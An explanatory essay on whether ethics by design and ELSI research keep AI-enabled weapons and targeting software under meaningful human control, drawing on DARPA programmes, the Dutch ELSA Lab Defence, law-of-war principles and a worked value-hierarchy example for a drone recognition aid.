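# Ethics by design and ELSI research in military AI: what they promise and whether they keep weapons under human control

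## Autonomy in weapons and what the two methods promise

Ethics by design and ELSI research are two methods for dealing with the moral and legal problems of a technology while engineers are still developing it. ELSI stands for "ethical, legal and social implications". ELSI researchers, mostly ethicists, lawyers and social scientists, study the technology and report what they find. Ethics by design affects the engineering more directly, because developers derive technical requirements from stated values and check the system against those requirements. Both methods began in civilian fields. Armed forces and arms makers have since adopted them for weapons and targeting software that contain artificial intelligence (AI), and use them to argue that such weapons can stay under human control.

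The argument matters more because no treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. A conference in Geneva in November 2026 might have opened negotiations on such a treaty, but it agreed only to continue work for another two years, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026). The general law of war applies in the meantime, but how much control a human keeps over a given weapon depends heavily on its designers and the army that uses it.

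### One strike, step by step

Suppose an air force wants to destroy a truck-mounted air-defence system the enemy has hidden near a village. The attack comes late in a long process that militaries call the targeting cycle. Doctrines divide this cycle differently, but Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, condense several of them into four phases: setting goals, identifying targets and choosing the means of attack, carrying out the mission, and assessing the result.

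A commander first decides that aircraft must be able to fly over the valley, which makes enemy air defences worth looking for. Software contributes little to this decision but a great deal to the next step, when analysts search hours of drone video and stacks of satellite images for the truck. Project Maven, a US Department of Defense programme, applies computer vision to such material to detect, classify and track objects. Finding and identifying are separate tasks, even if one program does both. A program finds the truck when it detects an object under the trees. It identifies the truck when it labels the object an "air-defence vehicle" rather than a "lorry with a crane", usually by comparing the object's shape or radar signature with a stored profile.

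*Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) describes in detail the fixed procedure that NATO then follows. Staff officers describe the truck, assess its value to the enemy and put it on a list of candidate targets. They check how good and how recent the intelligence is, whether the truck is a lawful military objective and whether their rules of engagement allow an attack. If it passes, planners rank it against other targets, match a weapon to it and estimate the harm to the village. Software can make recommendations at several of these steps, by ranking targets, proposing a munition or checking one data source against another. Judging an informant's credibility is harder to automate because it rests on qualitative assessment.

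An aircrew or drone operator receives the approved target and must make a "positive identification", which means confirming that the vehicle in view is the one the staff approved. Usually a person then picks out a particular truck and releases a weapon at it. Alternatively, an operator launches a loitering munition, a drone that circles over an area until its sensors detect a match and then dives on it, and sets it to look for any air-defence vehicle in the valley. In that case the operator chooses the category of target, and the weapon determines which vehicle in that category it hits, and when. After the attack, analysts assess the damage, again with software if they have it.

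Targets such as trucks can move, and many targets appear too late for this process. Militaries then use "dynamic targeting", which applies the same criteria in a shorter and less formal sequence. Software is already used at every stage from discovery to execution, as Sari shows, but no existing system automates the whole selection of a target.

### Autonomous weapons, decision support and the loop

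An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once a human has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human action. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war, explains that sensor readings matching a generalised target profile trigger the strike, so the user cannot know in advance exactly what the weapon will hit, or where and when. Such a weapon does not need AI. Landmines meet the definition, as does the Phalanx, a radar-guided naval gun that has shot at incoming threats without operator input during the engagement since 1980. Militaries have so far used most such weapons against missiles, radars and warships, in places without civilians, and a human supervisor can nearly always intervene. The ICRC worries that armies are moving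 away from these practices as they buy mobile, offensive systems and widen the range of targets.

A decision support system finds, ranks or recommends targets and leaves the decision to a human. If it classifies a school bus as a missile launcher, a person has to believe the error and act on it before anyone gets hurt, whereas an autonomous weapon that makes the same error will attack unless something stops it.

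The same equipment can fall on either side of this division. The American Patriot air-defence missile has a manual mode, in which the operator decides whether to engage the target, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages without the operator. The label therefore depends on the configuration and orders as much as on the hardware. Diplomats have faced a similar problem when a human chooses a group of targets and leaves the details to the weapon. In a September 2026 session that the United Nations transcribed, the chair of the Geneva expert group said that if the attackers have themselves picked out the group, such as one particular formation, that alone does not make the weapon autonomous. It can be autonomous if they have named only a class of objects and the system determines which ones to engage.

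People usually describe the human's position with three phrases:

- A human is *in the loop* when the system cannot attack until that person acts.
- A human is *on the loop* when the system can attack by itself while that person watches and can stop it.
- A human is *out of the loop* when nobody can intervene after activation, or nobody is watching.

Wolf notes in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* that decision support has a human in the loop by definition. This means only that a person must approve an attack. That person may have just ten seconds to decide and may see nothing beyond the software's own summary. Blanchard and Bruun warn that speed and automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output without adequate checking, can reduce the operator to a passive approver. A decision support system would then work in practice as an autonomous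 weapon.

US policy does not require a human in the loop, although American officials often say it does, as Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*. The Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon covers a system even if an operator can override it, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). In targeting doctrine revised in April 2026, the Pentagon expects a shift from humans initiating actions to AI initiating them while humans monitor, and allows that future wars may require fully autonomous systems, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. In the same story, a Pentagon official gives an assurance that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions".

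### The law any design has to meet

Three rules of the law of war govern each attack, and a fourth duty applies to the weapon before anyone uses it.

*Distinction*: attackers may aim only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects.

Under the rule of *proportionality*, even an attack on a lawful target is illegal if the attacker should expect civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the military advantage.

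The principle of *precaution* requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is lawful, and to take feasible steps to spare civilians.

In a weapons review, a state determines whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon in some or all circumstances. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires states to make this determination when they develop or acquire a new weapon.

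The air-defence truck is an easy case for distinction because it is a military objective by its nature and will still be one in an hour. A farmer's pickup is harder because it becomes a lawful target when fighters use it to carry ammunition and may stop being one when they hand it back. The ICRC argues that such classifications depend on context and values and are hard to reduce completely to a quantitative formula, which makes them difficult to write into software.

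Autonomy also raises the question of when a human performs these checks. The ICRC reads the law as requiring the user of an autonomous weapon to judge, when activating it, whether every strike it could make would be lawful, across the whole area and for as long as it stays active. The user can do this only if strict limits on targets, area and duration keep the number of possible outcomes small. Sari doubts that the duty to verify targets can be met this way. He argues that it applies to the particular person or object the weapon attacks, so an operator who has specified only a category of target cannot have fully met it at launch. The same problem arises for proportionality, since nobody can weigh the harm from striking a target before knowing which target it is. This disagreement gives legal significance to some choices that seem technical, such as how long a munition may circle and whether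 it sends back a picture before it dives, because they affect whether anyone verifies the target and who does so.

Weapons reviews clearly cover autonomous weapons, but Blanchard and Bruun find it less clear how far they cover decision-support software, which informs an attack but does not carry it out. A headquarters could therefore start using software that only recommends targets without the legal review that a new artillery shell must pass.

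### The two methods

ELSI research takes its name from the Human Genome Project, whose American funders began in 1990 to set aside part of the budget for work on the ethical, legal and social implications of genetics. In Europe it is usually called ELSA, with "aspects" replacing "implications". The programme that pays for the technology generally also pays for the research, which runs alongside the engineering. Researchers interview future users, analyse the law, hold workshops around imagined scenarios and write up what they learn. In the case of the strike on the truck, they might ask whether a young lieutenant feels able to reject a recommendation that the rest of the headquarters has already accepted, or who answers to the villagers if the label was wrong. They produce knowledge and advice, which the engineers may or may not use.

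Ethics by design is a development method based largely on value sensitive design, an older approach that Batya Friedman and colleagues created for computer systems in general. Developers first name a value, such as the operator's responsibility for the attack. They then interpret it for the case at hand. For example, an operator can hardly take responsibility for the label a system gives a target without being able to see the evidence for it. From this they derive a requirement, for instance that the screen must show the image details behind the label "air-defence vehicle" and let the operator open the original picture before approving a strike. Finally, they build the feature and test it. The result is a changed system, or at least a specification for one, which reflects the value only if every step has preserved it.

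### Three claims of rising strength

Advocates of the two methods seldom say exactly how much they are promising. A single European project contains the whole range. For the Future Combat Air System, a planned European network of fighter aircraft, drones and data links, developers built a simulator, the Ethical AI Demonstrator (E-AID). According to a critical article in Ethik und Militär, a journal on ethics and the armed forces, the simulator is meant to give a realistic picture of what AI can and cannot do and of its ethical implications. It is also meant to show which system design best helps operators reach balanced and conscious decisions. And the project's expert panel on responsible technology holds that Europe can keep the overall system under the control of an "informed, aware, and accountable human operator". These are quite different things to promise, and they separate into three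 claims:

Claim 1: The methods reveal problems early, while developers can still change the design.

Claim 2: The methods turn values into requirements that a system can demonstrably pass or fail.

Claim 3: The methods secure meaningful human control when soldiers use the system.

Claim 1 is modest and probably true at least sometimes. A report with a long list of concerns is not enough to show it, because a long enough list will contain something that later goes wrong. The evidence should be a dated record showing that a study identified a particular problem, that the engineers had not already dealt with it, and that they heard of it while the design could still be changed. The further claim that early warning leads to better weapons also requires evidence that the design changed as a result. A comparison with similar projects that had no such research would be better still, though military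 projects are rarely similar enough or open enough to allow one.

Claim 2 can be assessed by examining the requirement itself. "The system shall be explainable" is too vague to fail a test. An outsider could test a requirement such as "After ten seconds with the screen, nine out of ten trained operators can state correctly which features led to the label" (the numbers are only an illustration). Good evidence would include a written chain from value to requirement that others can dispute, and a case in which a system failed and was sent back for redesign. Even then, the test might measure something close to the value rather than the value itself. An operator may correctly repeat that the software picked out a radar and a cannon without being any better able to tell whether it was right. The ICRC's point about formulas also applies here, and it suggests that requirements will capture some values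 much better than others. Excessive harm to a village, for example, is much harder to specify than a time limit on a munition.

Only claim 3 bears on whether the weapons are acceptable, and it does not follow from the other two. Meaningful human control is the demand that humans stay in control of decisions to use force and responsible for them, though its exact content is disputed. On any serious reading, it concerns how people use a system, which the designer only partly determines. Blanchard and Bruun list three sets of factors that affect the risk of unintended harm: the conditions in which an army uses the system, the properties of the system's hardware and software, and the arrangements that determine who may authorise what. Ethics by design mainly addresses the second set. A commander can still undo the benefit of a careful interface by tripling the number of targets per shift. The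 critics in Ethik und Militär go further and argue that the design itself contains a conflict, because operators who use all the available background checks lose most of the speed for which the air force wanted AI, but must trust the output if they skip them.

Evidence for Claim 3 would have to come from how operators behave. In experiments, researchers could give operators a realistic workload, mix wrong recommendations in with right ones, and count how many wrong ones the operators catch with and without the features added through ethics by design. Wartime records would be stronger evidence if they showed how long operators looked at each recommendation, how many they rejected, and whether they rejected the wrong ones. Such records are scarce, and Anews notes that public information does not always establish how far humans took part in individual attacks.

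## ELSI research in defence

Since the Human Genome Project, the sponsor of a technology has usually also paid for the ELSI research on it. Critics have long called such programmes ineffective, because they hardly influence policy, and a "handmaiden of technology", because they promote it under the guise of education. Erasmus University Rotterdam repeats them in the plan for one of its own projects. Both criticisms matter more in defence, where the sponsor often intends to use the technology and can classify the research.

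In 2010 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the US military, asked the National Academies, an American scientific advisory body, how to address the ethical, legal and societal issues raised by such research. DARPA later assigned advisers on these issues to some of its programmes, and in 2022 the Netherlands funded a laboratory to study the same issues in Dutch defence.

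### The National Academies framework

The National Academies' *Emerging and Readily Available Technologies and National Security* summarises the committee's answer, which is mostly a long list of questions. Many concern particular groups: researchers, users, adversaries, police and civilian users, military organisations, noncombatants and other nations. They include whether adversaries will follow if the United States develops a technology, and whether American restraint could lead others to hold back. Other questions span several groups, such as whether an application hands responsibility to nonhuman systems to an unacceptable degree, and what minimum standard it must meet if it takes over a responsibility that humans used to hold.

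The questions are quite well suited to the software that searches drone video for an air-defence truck. A reviewer using them would ask, for instance, whether police forces might later want the same software. But the questions come with no standard for deciding which answers are good enough.

The committee also recommends who should do what, and when:

- Senior leaders of the agency declare publicly that they care about these issues and make a named part of management accountable for them.
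- Before a project starts, the agency screens the proposal. If it raises serious concerns, reviewers ask how likely and how grave the problems are and whether anything would reduce them. The programme manager can then halt the project, change it or go ahead.
- While the work runs, the agency watches every project for new issues and corrects course where necessary.
- The agency talks to the public as needed, and from time to time it reviews its own ELSI procedures.
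- Agencies train their programme managers and bring in outside experts, while universities help their researchers, perhaps by adapting the ELSI reviews they already have.

An agency may ignore these recommendations. DARPA paid for the study. Its most demanding element is the option to halt a project, but the committee describes this as something for the programme manager to consider. The Institute for Progress warns in *How DARPA can anticipate downside risk* that managers asked to forecast the risks of projects they champion may face pressure to play down those risks.

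The committee also wants to limit the demands that ELSI policies place on projects, and asks for a "light footprint". Monitoring should identify new issues without reopening the debate over the project as first described, and the only reason the summary gives for reviewing the procedures is to avoid undue burdens on programmes. The committee acknowledges that ELSI concerns are very hard to anticipate accurately at the start, and that classified projects have fewer people to anticipate them.

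### DARPA's advisers

Rebecca Crootof, a law professor who became DARPA's first ELSI Visiting Scholar, explains that the agency's programme managers choose the problem, set the measures of success, pick the contractors and decide which designs survive. An adviser may therefore change a weapon's design in one conversation by convincing a single manager, but has little recourse if that fails, because nobody at DARPA faces legal liability for these choices (Crootof, 2024, *Front- and Back-End Accountability for Military AI*). Crootof thinks the lack of liability is right under existing legal standards and describes her job as encouraging moral accountability.

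DARPA's most public ELSI work comes from biology. Its Safe Genes programme, which began in 2017, developed ways to control and reverse genome editing, including gene drives, engineered genes that spread through a population faster than normal inheritance allows. DARPA planned to spend $65 million on the programme over four years, according to Harvard Medical School's *Safeguarding Genes*. Independent ELSI experts advised the programme, and DARPA also paid for ethics work within the research teams. *Interdisciplinary development of a standardized introduction to gene drives for lay audiences* describes one such team in California, where social scientists worked alongside laboratories engineering mosquitoes to control a species that carries dengue and Zika.

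Safe Genes researchers published an explanation of gene drives for lay readers and a study of how to involve local communities, and DARPA brought people together to draft a code of ethics for the field. These are real results that outsiders can check. Constraints imposed by the advisers are harder to find. DARPA confined all the work to biosecure facilities, but DARPA's *Safe Genes* presents this as a safety rule alongside the ELSI advice and does not credit the advisers with it. The programme also made DARPA the world's largest government funder of gene-drive research, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Defense Agencies Grapple with Gene Drives*, which quotes a policy researcher who welcomed the money but had qualms about the military's interest. Advisers hired by the military to help with its gene-drive programme are badly placed to settle whether the military should have such a programme.

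Urban Reconnaissance through Supervised Autonomy (URSA) was closer to the battlefield. Its drones were to fly ahead of a patrol in a city, approach unknown people, give them a warning or an instruction such as "turn north", and record how they responded. A human would then judge whether each person was a threat. Although URSA was not a weapon, a soldier deciding whether to shoot might well rely on its reports.

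DARPA assembled a panel of lawyers, ethicists, philosophers and other academics before it awarded contracts worth $22.6 million to four firms. The panel met every quarter and gave written technical guidance, as the programme manager, Lieutenant Colonel Philip Root, explained in Nextgov/FCW's *Can battlefield drones spot threats to troops?* (2019). One adviser, the defence analyst Paul Scharre, was surprised that DARPA had chosen this programme for the experiment, since supervised drones seemed to him to raise few hard questions. He worried about how the system would present information. In Defense One's *Here's the Key Innovation in DARPA AI Project* (2019), he was comfortable with machines that report facts about a person, but less so with machines that judge them.

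*Day Zero Ethics for Military AI* (Daniels and Williams, 2020) gives an example of how URSA's advisers reasoned. Daniels and Williams worked at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research organisation, on a team that DARPA funded. The law of war requires soldiers to treat a person of unknown status as a civilian. A system that cannot tell whether someone is a civilian must therefore check with a human before it does anything that might cause that person disproportionate harm. The check takes time, so developers have to work out how long an operator needs and build the delay into the design. Daniels and Williams also recommend separate ethics documentation, in plain language, that records what the system depends on, where it could fail and which research is missing. To help produce it, developers would go through a whole mission and mark each point where a decision passes between human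 and machine.

The project seems to have needed this advice. Root told Nextgov/FCW that once noncombatants had been given every chance to leave, anyone who remained "would then have hostile intent". That would reverse the legal presumption. Shortly afterwards he gave several innocent reasons for staying, including deafness, and conceded that the drones might terrorise the population and make matters worse.

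According to Crootof, the working group asked for a more explainable system and a more intuitive interface that was less likely to bias its user. The contractors responded with changes that gave operators more information and options and lowered the risk of some accidents. This is the clearest American case of ELSI advice altering a military system, although Crootof does not date each recommendation or compare operators' performance before and after the changes.

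DARPA nearly made such a comparison. In the podcast interview *Rebecca Crootof on AI, DARPA, and the ELSI Framework* (Frazier, Crootof and Patja, 2024), Crootof recalls serving on the ELSI group of an unnamed programme that sounds very much like URSA. DARPA had planned to build the group's ideas into one track of the programme and leave them out of another. The contractors liked the recommendations so much that nobody wanted to build the version without them, and DARPA abandoned the test. The contractor that adopted the most recommendations was also the only one to meet every technical target and move to the next phase.

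Crootof takes this as a sign that ELSI advice improves technology. That may be right, but the best engineers may also be the readiest to take good advice, and a handful of firms is far too few to tell. A bigger problem is that the contractors regarded every recommendation as simply good engineering. The account therefore shows that advisers can succeed when a recommendation serves both ethics and performance. It includes no example of the harder case, in which a safeguard makes a system slower or less useful to the army.

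DARPA appointed Crootof as visiting scholar in 2024 to try to make the practice routine across the agency, which starts about 50 programmes a year, according to its *Discussing ethical, legal, and societal implication considerations* (2024). She introduced an assessment for every new programme, held while the manager is still deciding on its structure and targets. She or an outside expert first makes sure they understand the problem and the proposed solutions. They then work with the programme team to identify issues that will arise during the research, such as rules on animal experiments. Next, they assume that everything works and ask who would use the technology, who would suffer from it, what countermeasures an enemy might develop and what training users would need. Finally, the adviser makes recommendations, such as consulting the agency's lawyers, holding a workshop with affected groups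 or changing a measure of success.

Crootof said it would be a failure if people filled in the worksheet and considered ELSI done. She wanted managers and contractors to keep asking such questions throughout a programme, and some already did. One manager working on a silent magnetic drive for submarines had planned research into its effects on the marine environment before she arrived, so that research can't count as a success for her assessment.

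The adviser's recommendations do not bind the manager, and DARPA pays for the whole process. The public sees little of it. Crootof spent most of her first six months on programmes that DARPA had not yet approved and that she was not allowed to discuss. She writes that finding a harmful use "might scuttle a program", but names none that DARPA dropped for this reason. Her published examples include concerns that led to more research. Augmented-reality headsets could help pilots avoid forbidden targets, but an enemy could corrupt the headsets' data or make their wearers sick, so DARPA started another programme to guard against such attacks. It also launched ASIMOV, which aims to measure the ethical performance of autonomous systems.

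### The Dutch laboratory

The ELSA Lab Defence has a different kind of sponsor. The Dutch research council and the Netherlands AI Coalition, a public-private network, called for proposals on "human-centric AI", and an independent committee of the council approved five laboratories, including this one, in January 2022. A research council neither buys nor sells weapons, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest. The laboratory is still a public-private consortium, however, and Mondai's *ELSA-lab DEFENCE*, which describes the laboratory's plans, starts from the position that the Dutch armed forces need AI in order to become more efficient, effective and secure.

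Leiden University and the Asser Institute both list the laboratory among their research projects, on pages titled *ELSA Lab Defence*. Under the Dutch model, companies, government, researchers and the general public all take part. In 4TU.Ethics' *In pursuit of the ELSA pathway* (2023), a laboratory member adds civil-society groups and supervisory bodies to the usual membership. This is a much wider group than a DARPA manager and an adviser. In principle, a soldier, a programmer and a member of the public could all comment on the same design.

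The researchers are developing a method for analysing, designing and evaluating military AI in a particular context. They combine value sensitive design with work on explainable algorithms and human-machine cooperation, and use case studies to adapt this combination to defence. Some case studies cover partly or fully autonomous robots, and others cover AI that defends against "cognitive warfare" (attempts to manipulate what people believe). The researchers also study how soldiers and the public see military AI, and how these views change over time and between situations.

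The emphasis on context is sensible, since an armed robot guarding an empty runway raises different problems from the same robot in a town. But it also makes the laboratory harder to judge. If the laboratory gives no standard answers, an outsider cannot easily tell whether it has applied a consistent test or has found, case by case, that each system is acceptable under some conditions. Mondai's account leaves open which systems are acceptable at all, but it treats too little use of AI as a risk, as well as too much. The criteria for every Dutch ELSA laboratory include a duty to scale up solutions and pass them on to society, but no duty to recommend that someone stop.

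The laboratory plans to become an independent advisory agency, whose recommendations the armed forces could decline. Like every ELSA laboratory, it must communicate its findings transparently. The Netherlands AI Coalition has given it a chapter in its *Magazine ELSA Labs* (2023) and another in its *ELSA Labs magazine* (2024), an issue on methods. Leiden lists the project as running until 2027. In their descriptions of the laboratory, Mondai, Leiden and the Asser Institute set out its aims and methods but do not name any military system it has changed or stopped.

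### The charge of legitimation

Jens Hälterlein and Jutta Weber, media sociologists at Paderborn University, think that work of this kind does harm even when the researchers mean well. They make the charge in "ELSI goes to War", an abstract in the Asser Institute's *DILEMA 2023 Conference* (2023). Their starting point is a sociological theory of how criticism changes society, sometimes in ways the critics never wanted. The argument runs roughly as follows:

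Liberal democracies have to justify their wars, especially when their soldiers die for something other than defending their own country. Autonomous weapons make this easier, because governments can say the weapons reduce the danger to soldiers and civilians.

Premise 2: Critics threaten this justification when they warn that humans will lose control of the weapons and responsibility for them.

Armed forces and developers have responded to criticism by turning parts of it into voluntary commitments, including responsible AI, ethics by design and ELSI research.

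Premise 4: The voluntary commitments could make binding law seem unnecessary, and so weaken the demand for it.

Premise 5: The commitments do not give humans meaningful control over the weapons.

Conclusion: Sponsored ethics research helps to make autonomous weapons acceptable without constraining them.

The argument does not depend on bad faith. In the paper's abstract, Hälterlein and Weber call the turn to voluntary ethics an unintended result of the criticism. Their later article in Ethik und Militär, *Meaningful human control and complex human machine assemblages*, is harsher. There they count talk of responsible AI among the "evasive maneuvers" of major powers, the military and the arms industry. They conclude that states should outlaw autonomous weapons, and they ask whether engineers who take values seriously should refuse to work on military technology at all.

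They have good evidence that the critics made an impression. Surveys in several countries in 2017 and 2018 found majorities against autonomous weapons. In 2018 more than 200 technology companies pledged not to help develop them, and about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against the company's work on Project Maven. Their claim that human control fails rests on the Future Combat Air System's simulator, where they find a conflict between speed and careful checking. Even if they are right about that simulator, other ELSI projects may not fail in the same way. URSA's advisers, for example, wanted to build in time for the operator to check.

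Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, makes a related criticism that would hold even if no treaty were possible. *On the new demise of ethics* (Schwarz, 2025) argues that ethics has gone missing as AI becomes part of the basic equipment of armed forces. In September 2026 she turned to the language of responsibility in *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI* (Schwarz, 2026). She grants that efforts to build responsibility into technology are important, but objects that they mostly address what a system must do to comply with the law, and a lawful act can still be wrong. She sees responsibility as a relation between people, in which the person under attack counts as a human being and not as a data point. The label "responsible AI" can cover so much that it may strip responsibility of this meaning. She would rather ask whether what we are doing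 now is likely to lead to a more violent future.

URSA is an example of what she means. The advisers could usefully work out how long an operator needs before acting against an unknown person, but their calculation rests on the assumption that an army will send drones to interrogate people in the streets of their own city. The National Academies' questions also cover future generations and the value of restraint, so ELSI research need not be as narrow as Schwarz fears, though in practice the answers go to a manager who is responsible for running the programme.

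### Influence from inside and outside

The usual reply is that advisers inside the project have more influence than outsiders, because the military will build these systems anyway and someone who sees the design early can prevent harms that a protester will only hear about later. Crootof comes close to this view when she argues that responsible development can reduce some harms, "yes, even weapons research and development", though she does not compare herself with outside critics. She also continued to speak out after joining DARPA. In the same article, she argues for a legal mechanism to compensate all civilians harmed in war, including by accidents and lawful attacks, because careful design will never prevent every accident.

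Some statements by ELSI's own supporters fit the charge of legitimation fairly well. Daniels and Williams recommend early ethical analysis partly because problems found late could prevent a system's deployment, and they hope it will build trust among worried citizens and technology workers. The National Academies committee writes that regular public engagement helps to "defuse complaints" that an agency has ignored certain views. Sponsors evidently value this research partly because it helps projects continue. This motive can still lead to real improvements, but it also gives sponsors a reason to prefer advice that lets a project go ahead.

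The premise about binding law is much weaker. Hälterlein and Weber say only that voluntary tools *could* make such law obsolete, and their abstract cites no government that gave up on a treaty because it had an ethics programme. There are other explanations for the deadlock, and they would hold even without ELSI research. In the same conference volume, Marcel Schliebs and Vanessa Vohs argue that states ban a weapon when they share an interest in doing without it and can verify that others comply. Great-power rivalry undermines the shared interest, and nobody can easily inspect secret algorithms and training data.

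ELSI research might make regulation easier. Stefanie Tompkins, then DARPA's director, said in DefenseScoop's *DARPA moves to mitigate possible unintended consequences of AI* (2024) that programmes should give policymakers the information they need, because policymakers without it tend towards extreme answers such as a ban. Supporters of a ban will take this as an admission that the research is meant to help prevent one.

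The record on influence favours the insiders less clearly than their reply suggests. Advisers improved URSA's interface, which no protester could have done, but outsiders have won the kind of restrictions that advisers can only recommend. Around 2003, some members of Congress and the American Civil Liberties Union attacked Total Information Awareness, a DARPA programme for extracting intelligence from large amounts of data, as a threat to privacy. Congress then passed a law limiting how the programme could use its funds, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2020) recounts. In 2022, after years of public criticism of autonomous weapons, five robot makers, including Boston Dynamics, declared that they would not arm their robots. Outside pressure can also fail, as it did when Project Maven continued despite the Google protest.

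This comparison is partly unfair to the advisers, because anyone can read a law in which Congress restricts a programme, whereas a DARPA manager who drops an idea after talking to an adviser leaves no public record. The lack of a known cancellation is therefore only weak evidence that ELSI advice never stops a project. DARPA could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing each year how many proposals it had assessed, changed and abandoned on ELSI grounds, without revealing what they were. Until it does, outsiders have little reason to assume that the advisers are influential.

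The choice of advisers may matter as much as their advice. DARPA looked for philosophers to work on ASIMOV at far higher pay than philosophers usually earn. When asked about the search, Peter Asaro, a philosopher and arms-control campaigner, wondered in The New Republic how many would want to work for the military. Those who think a weapon should not exist will mostly stay away, so the panel loses the members most likely to recommend stopping the work.

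Public funding does not have to produce this result. Germany's research ministry funded the project in which Hälterlein and Weber concluded that states should outlaw autonomous weapons. The Dutch research council, which funds the ELSA Lab Defence, also funded the project behind the conference where they presented that conclusion. The Dutch lab is therefore freer than DARPA's advisers to tell its sponsor something unwelcome. It could strongly answer the charge of legitimation by publishing a recommendation that would reduce the armed forces' speed or firepower, along with their response.

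## Ethics by design: from values to technical requirements

Ethics by design is an attempt to give moral values the same standing in a specification as range or battery life. An engineering team can ignore an ELSI adviser's advice, but a requirement is harder to ignore because somebody will test for it and the customer can refuse a system that fails.

Suppose a company is developing a recognition aid for the drone that searches the valley for air-defence trucks. The aid picks out vehicles in the video and labels each one for the operator. The air force requires the aid to "protect civilians". The engineers can't program or test a requirement that vague, so they have to make it more specific.

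### Investigating the values

Most versions of ethics by design borrow from value sensitive design. Its practitioners carry out conceptual, empirical and technical investigations, as Winkler and Spiekermann (2018) explain in *Twenty years of value sensitive design*.

The conceptual investigation starts by identifying who has a stake in the system. The direct stakeholders are the people who use it, namely the drone operator, the analysts and the commander. Indirect stakeholders don't use it but are affected by it. They include the aircrew who will fly over the valley, the villagers, passing lorry drivers and even the crew of the air-defence truck. The team considers how the aid could help or harm each group, and then defines the values at stake. Protecting civilians, for example, could mean not attacking them by mistake, but it could also mean keeping their only road open.

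In the empirical investigation, the team uses interviews, surveys, prototypes or workshops to check its ideas against what people think and do. Operators who try a mock-up might read "87% air-defence vehicle" as a certain identification. The villagers are harder to consult, because a company can hardly interview people in a valley that its customer may bomb. It would have to rely on substitutes, such as aid workers or survivors of earlier air campaigns.

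The technical investigation examines which features would support or undermine these values. The engineers might have the aid show the parts of the image that led to the label instead of the percentage, or give no label when the picture is poor. They then go back to the operators, whose reactions may show that the team had misunderstood the value. Winkler and Spiekermann consider this iteration a cornerstone of the approach.

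### From "protect civilians" to a pass or fail

Value sensitive design gives a team plenty to think about but does not tell it how to write a requirement. Ibo van de Poel, a philosopher of technology at Delft, proposed the "value hierarchy" for this purpose in 2013. Engineers translate a value into norms, which say how to act for the sake of the value, and then translate the norms into design requirements. One of his examples was chicken husbandry, according to Delft Design for Values (2018). For the recognition aid, one branch of the hierarchy might look like this (all the numbers are invented):

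- Value: protect civilians.
- Norm: the aid must not present a vehicle as a military target while there is real doubt about it.
- Requirement: if the aid's confidence in the label "air-defence vehicle" is below 95%, it must abstain and display "unknown".
- Test: engineers show the aid 1,000 images of air-defence vehicles and 1,000 of civilian trucks. It passes if it never displays the label below the threshold and if at least 95% of the labels it does display are correct.

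Engineers can also read the hierarchy from the bottom up, as Dignum (2017) points out in *Responsible Autonomy*. Each level exists for the sake of the one above it, but someone has to judge whether meeting the requirement counts as following the norm, and whether following the norm counts as honouring the value. Logic alone can't settle this. IoF2020, a European project on farm technology, stresses in its guide *How do we integrate these values in our solution?* that designers translate one layer into the next and do not deduce it. Some meaning is lost in this translation, as in any other.

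The norm covers only mistakes about the vehicle, so it does not protect a family living beside a real air-defence truck that the aid has labelled correctly. The engineers can partly close this gap by adding branches, such as a norm about nearby buildings and a requirement to mark every house within the blast radius. But no fixed number programmed into the drone can determine whether an attack would be proportionate.

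More meaning is lost when "real doubt" becomes a score. The software calculates this score from the image, and 95% means "right 95 times out of 100" only if the developers have calibrated it, and only for images like the ones they used. The score also covers only doubt about what kind of object is in the image. The aid may give "farmer's pickup" a high score but be unable to detect whether the pickup is carrying ammunition. The requirement also doesn't stop an impatient operator from attacking a vehicle marked "unknown".

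A less obvious problem is that the test's mix of vehicles differs from the valley's. Suppose the aid correctly labels 900 of the test's 1,000 air-defence vehicles and mislabels 10 of its 1,000 civilian trucks as air-defence vehicles. Of those 910 labels, 99% are right, so the aid passes comfortably. But over the valley, the drone films 10 air-defence vehicles and 2,000 civilian trucks. If the aid's error rates stay the same, it will correctly label 9 air-defence vehicles and mislabel 20 trucks. More than two thirds of the "air-defence vehicles" on the operator's screen will be civilian trucks.

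These errors don't require a malfunction, because air-defence vehicles made up half the test images but are rare in the valley. Even with a small error rate, trucks mislabelled as air-defence vehicles far outnumber the correctly labelled ones. The engineers could test with a more realistic mix, and add bad weather, tarpaulins and decoys. But they don't know the mix in a future war, and the enemy will try to change it. A pass therefore has to come with a statement of the conditions in which it holds, and someone has to make sure that the operator's headquarters reads it.

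Still, the technical requirements give people something specific to dispute. Anyone can challenge the 95%, the choice of images or the missing branch for nearby houses, whereas "protect civilians" is too general to challenge in this way. The aid can also fail the test. In this limited sense the method can fulfil Claim 2, though the valley example shows that an aid can pass the test and still fall far short of protecting civilians.

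### Fitting the requirements into a project

A values hierarchy won't change much unless somebody puts it into the project plan. *Ethics By Design and Ethics of Use Approaches for Artificial Intelligence* (Dainow and Brey, 2021) gives the most detailed instructions for doing so. Dainow and Brey wrote it for researchers seeking EU funding, at the European Commission's request, but following it is voluntary and the Commission does not treat it as official EU guidance.

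Dainow and Brey arrange the method in five layers, from abstract to concrete. The first layer contains six ethical principles, including human agency, well-being, and accountability and oversight. The second contains ethical requirements, which may concern the system or the organisation that builds it. The third consists of guidelines, mostly specific tasks for particular points in the project. In the fourth, developers fit these tasks into the development methodology they already use. The fifth contains tools for carrying out the tasks, such as standard datasheets that record where a dataset came from.

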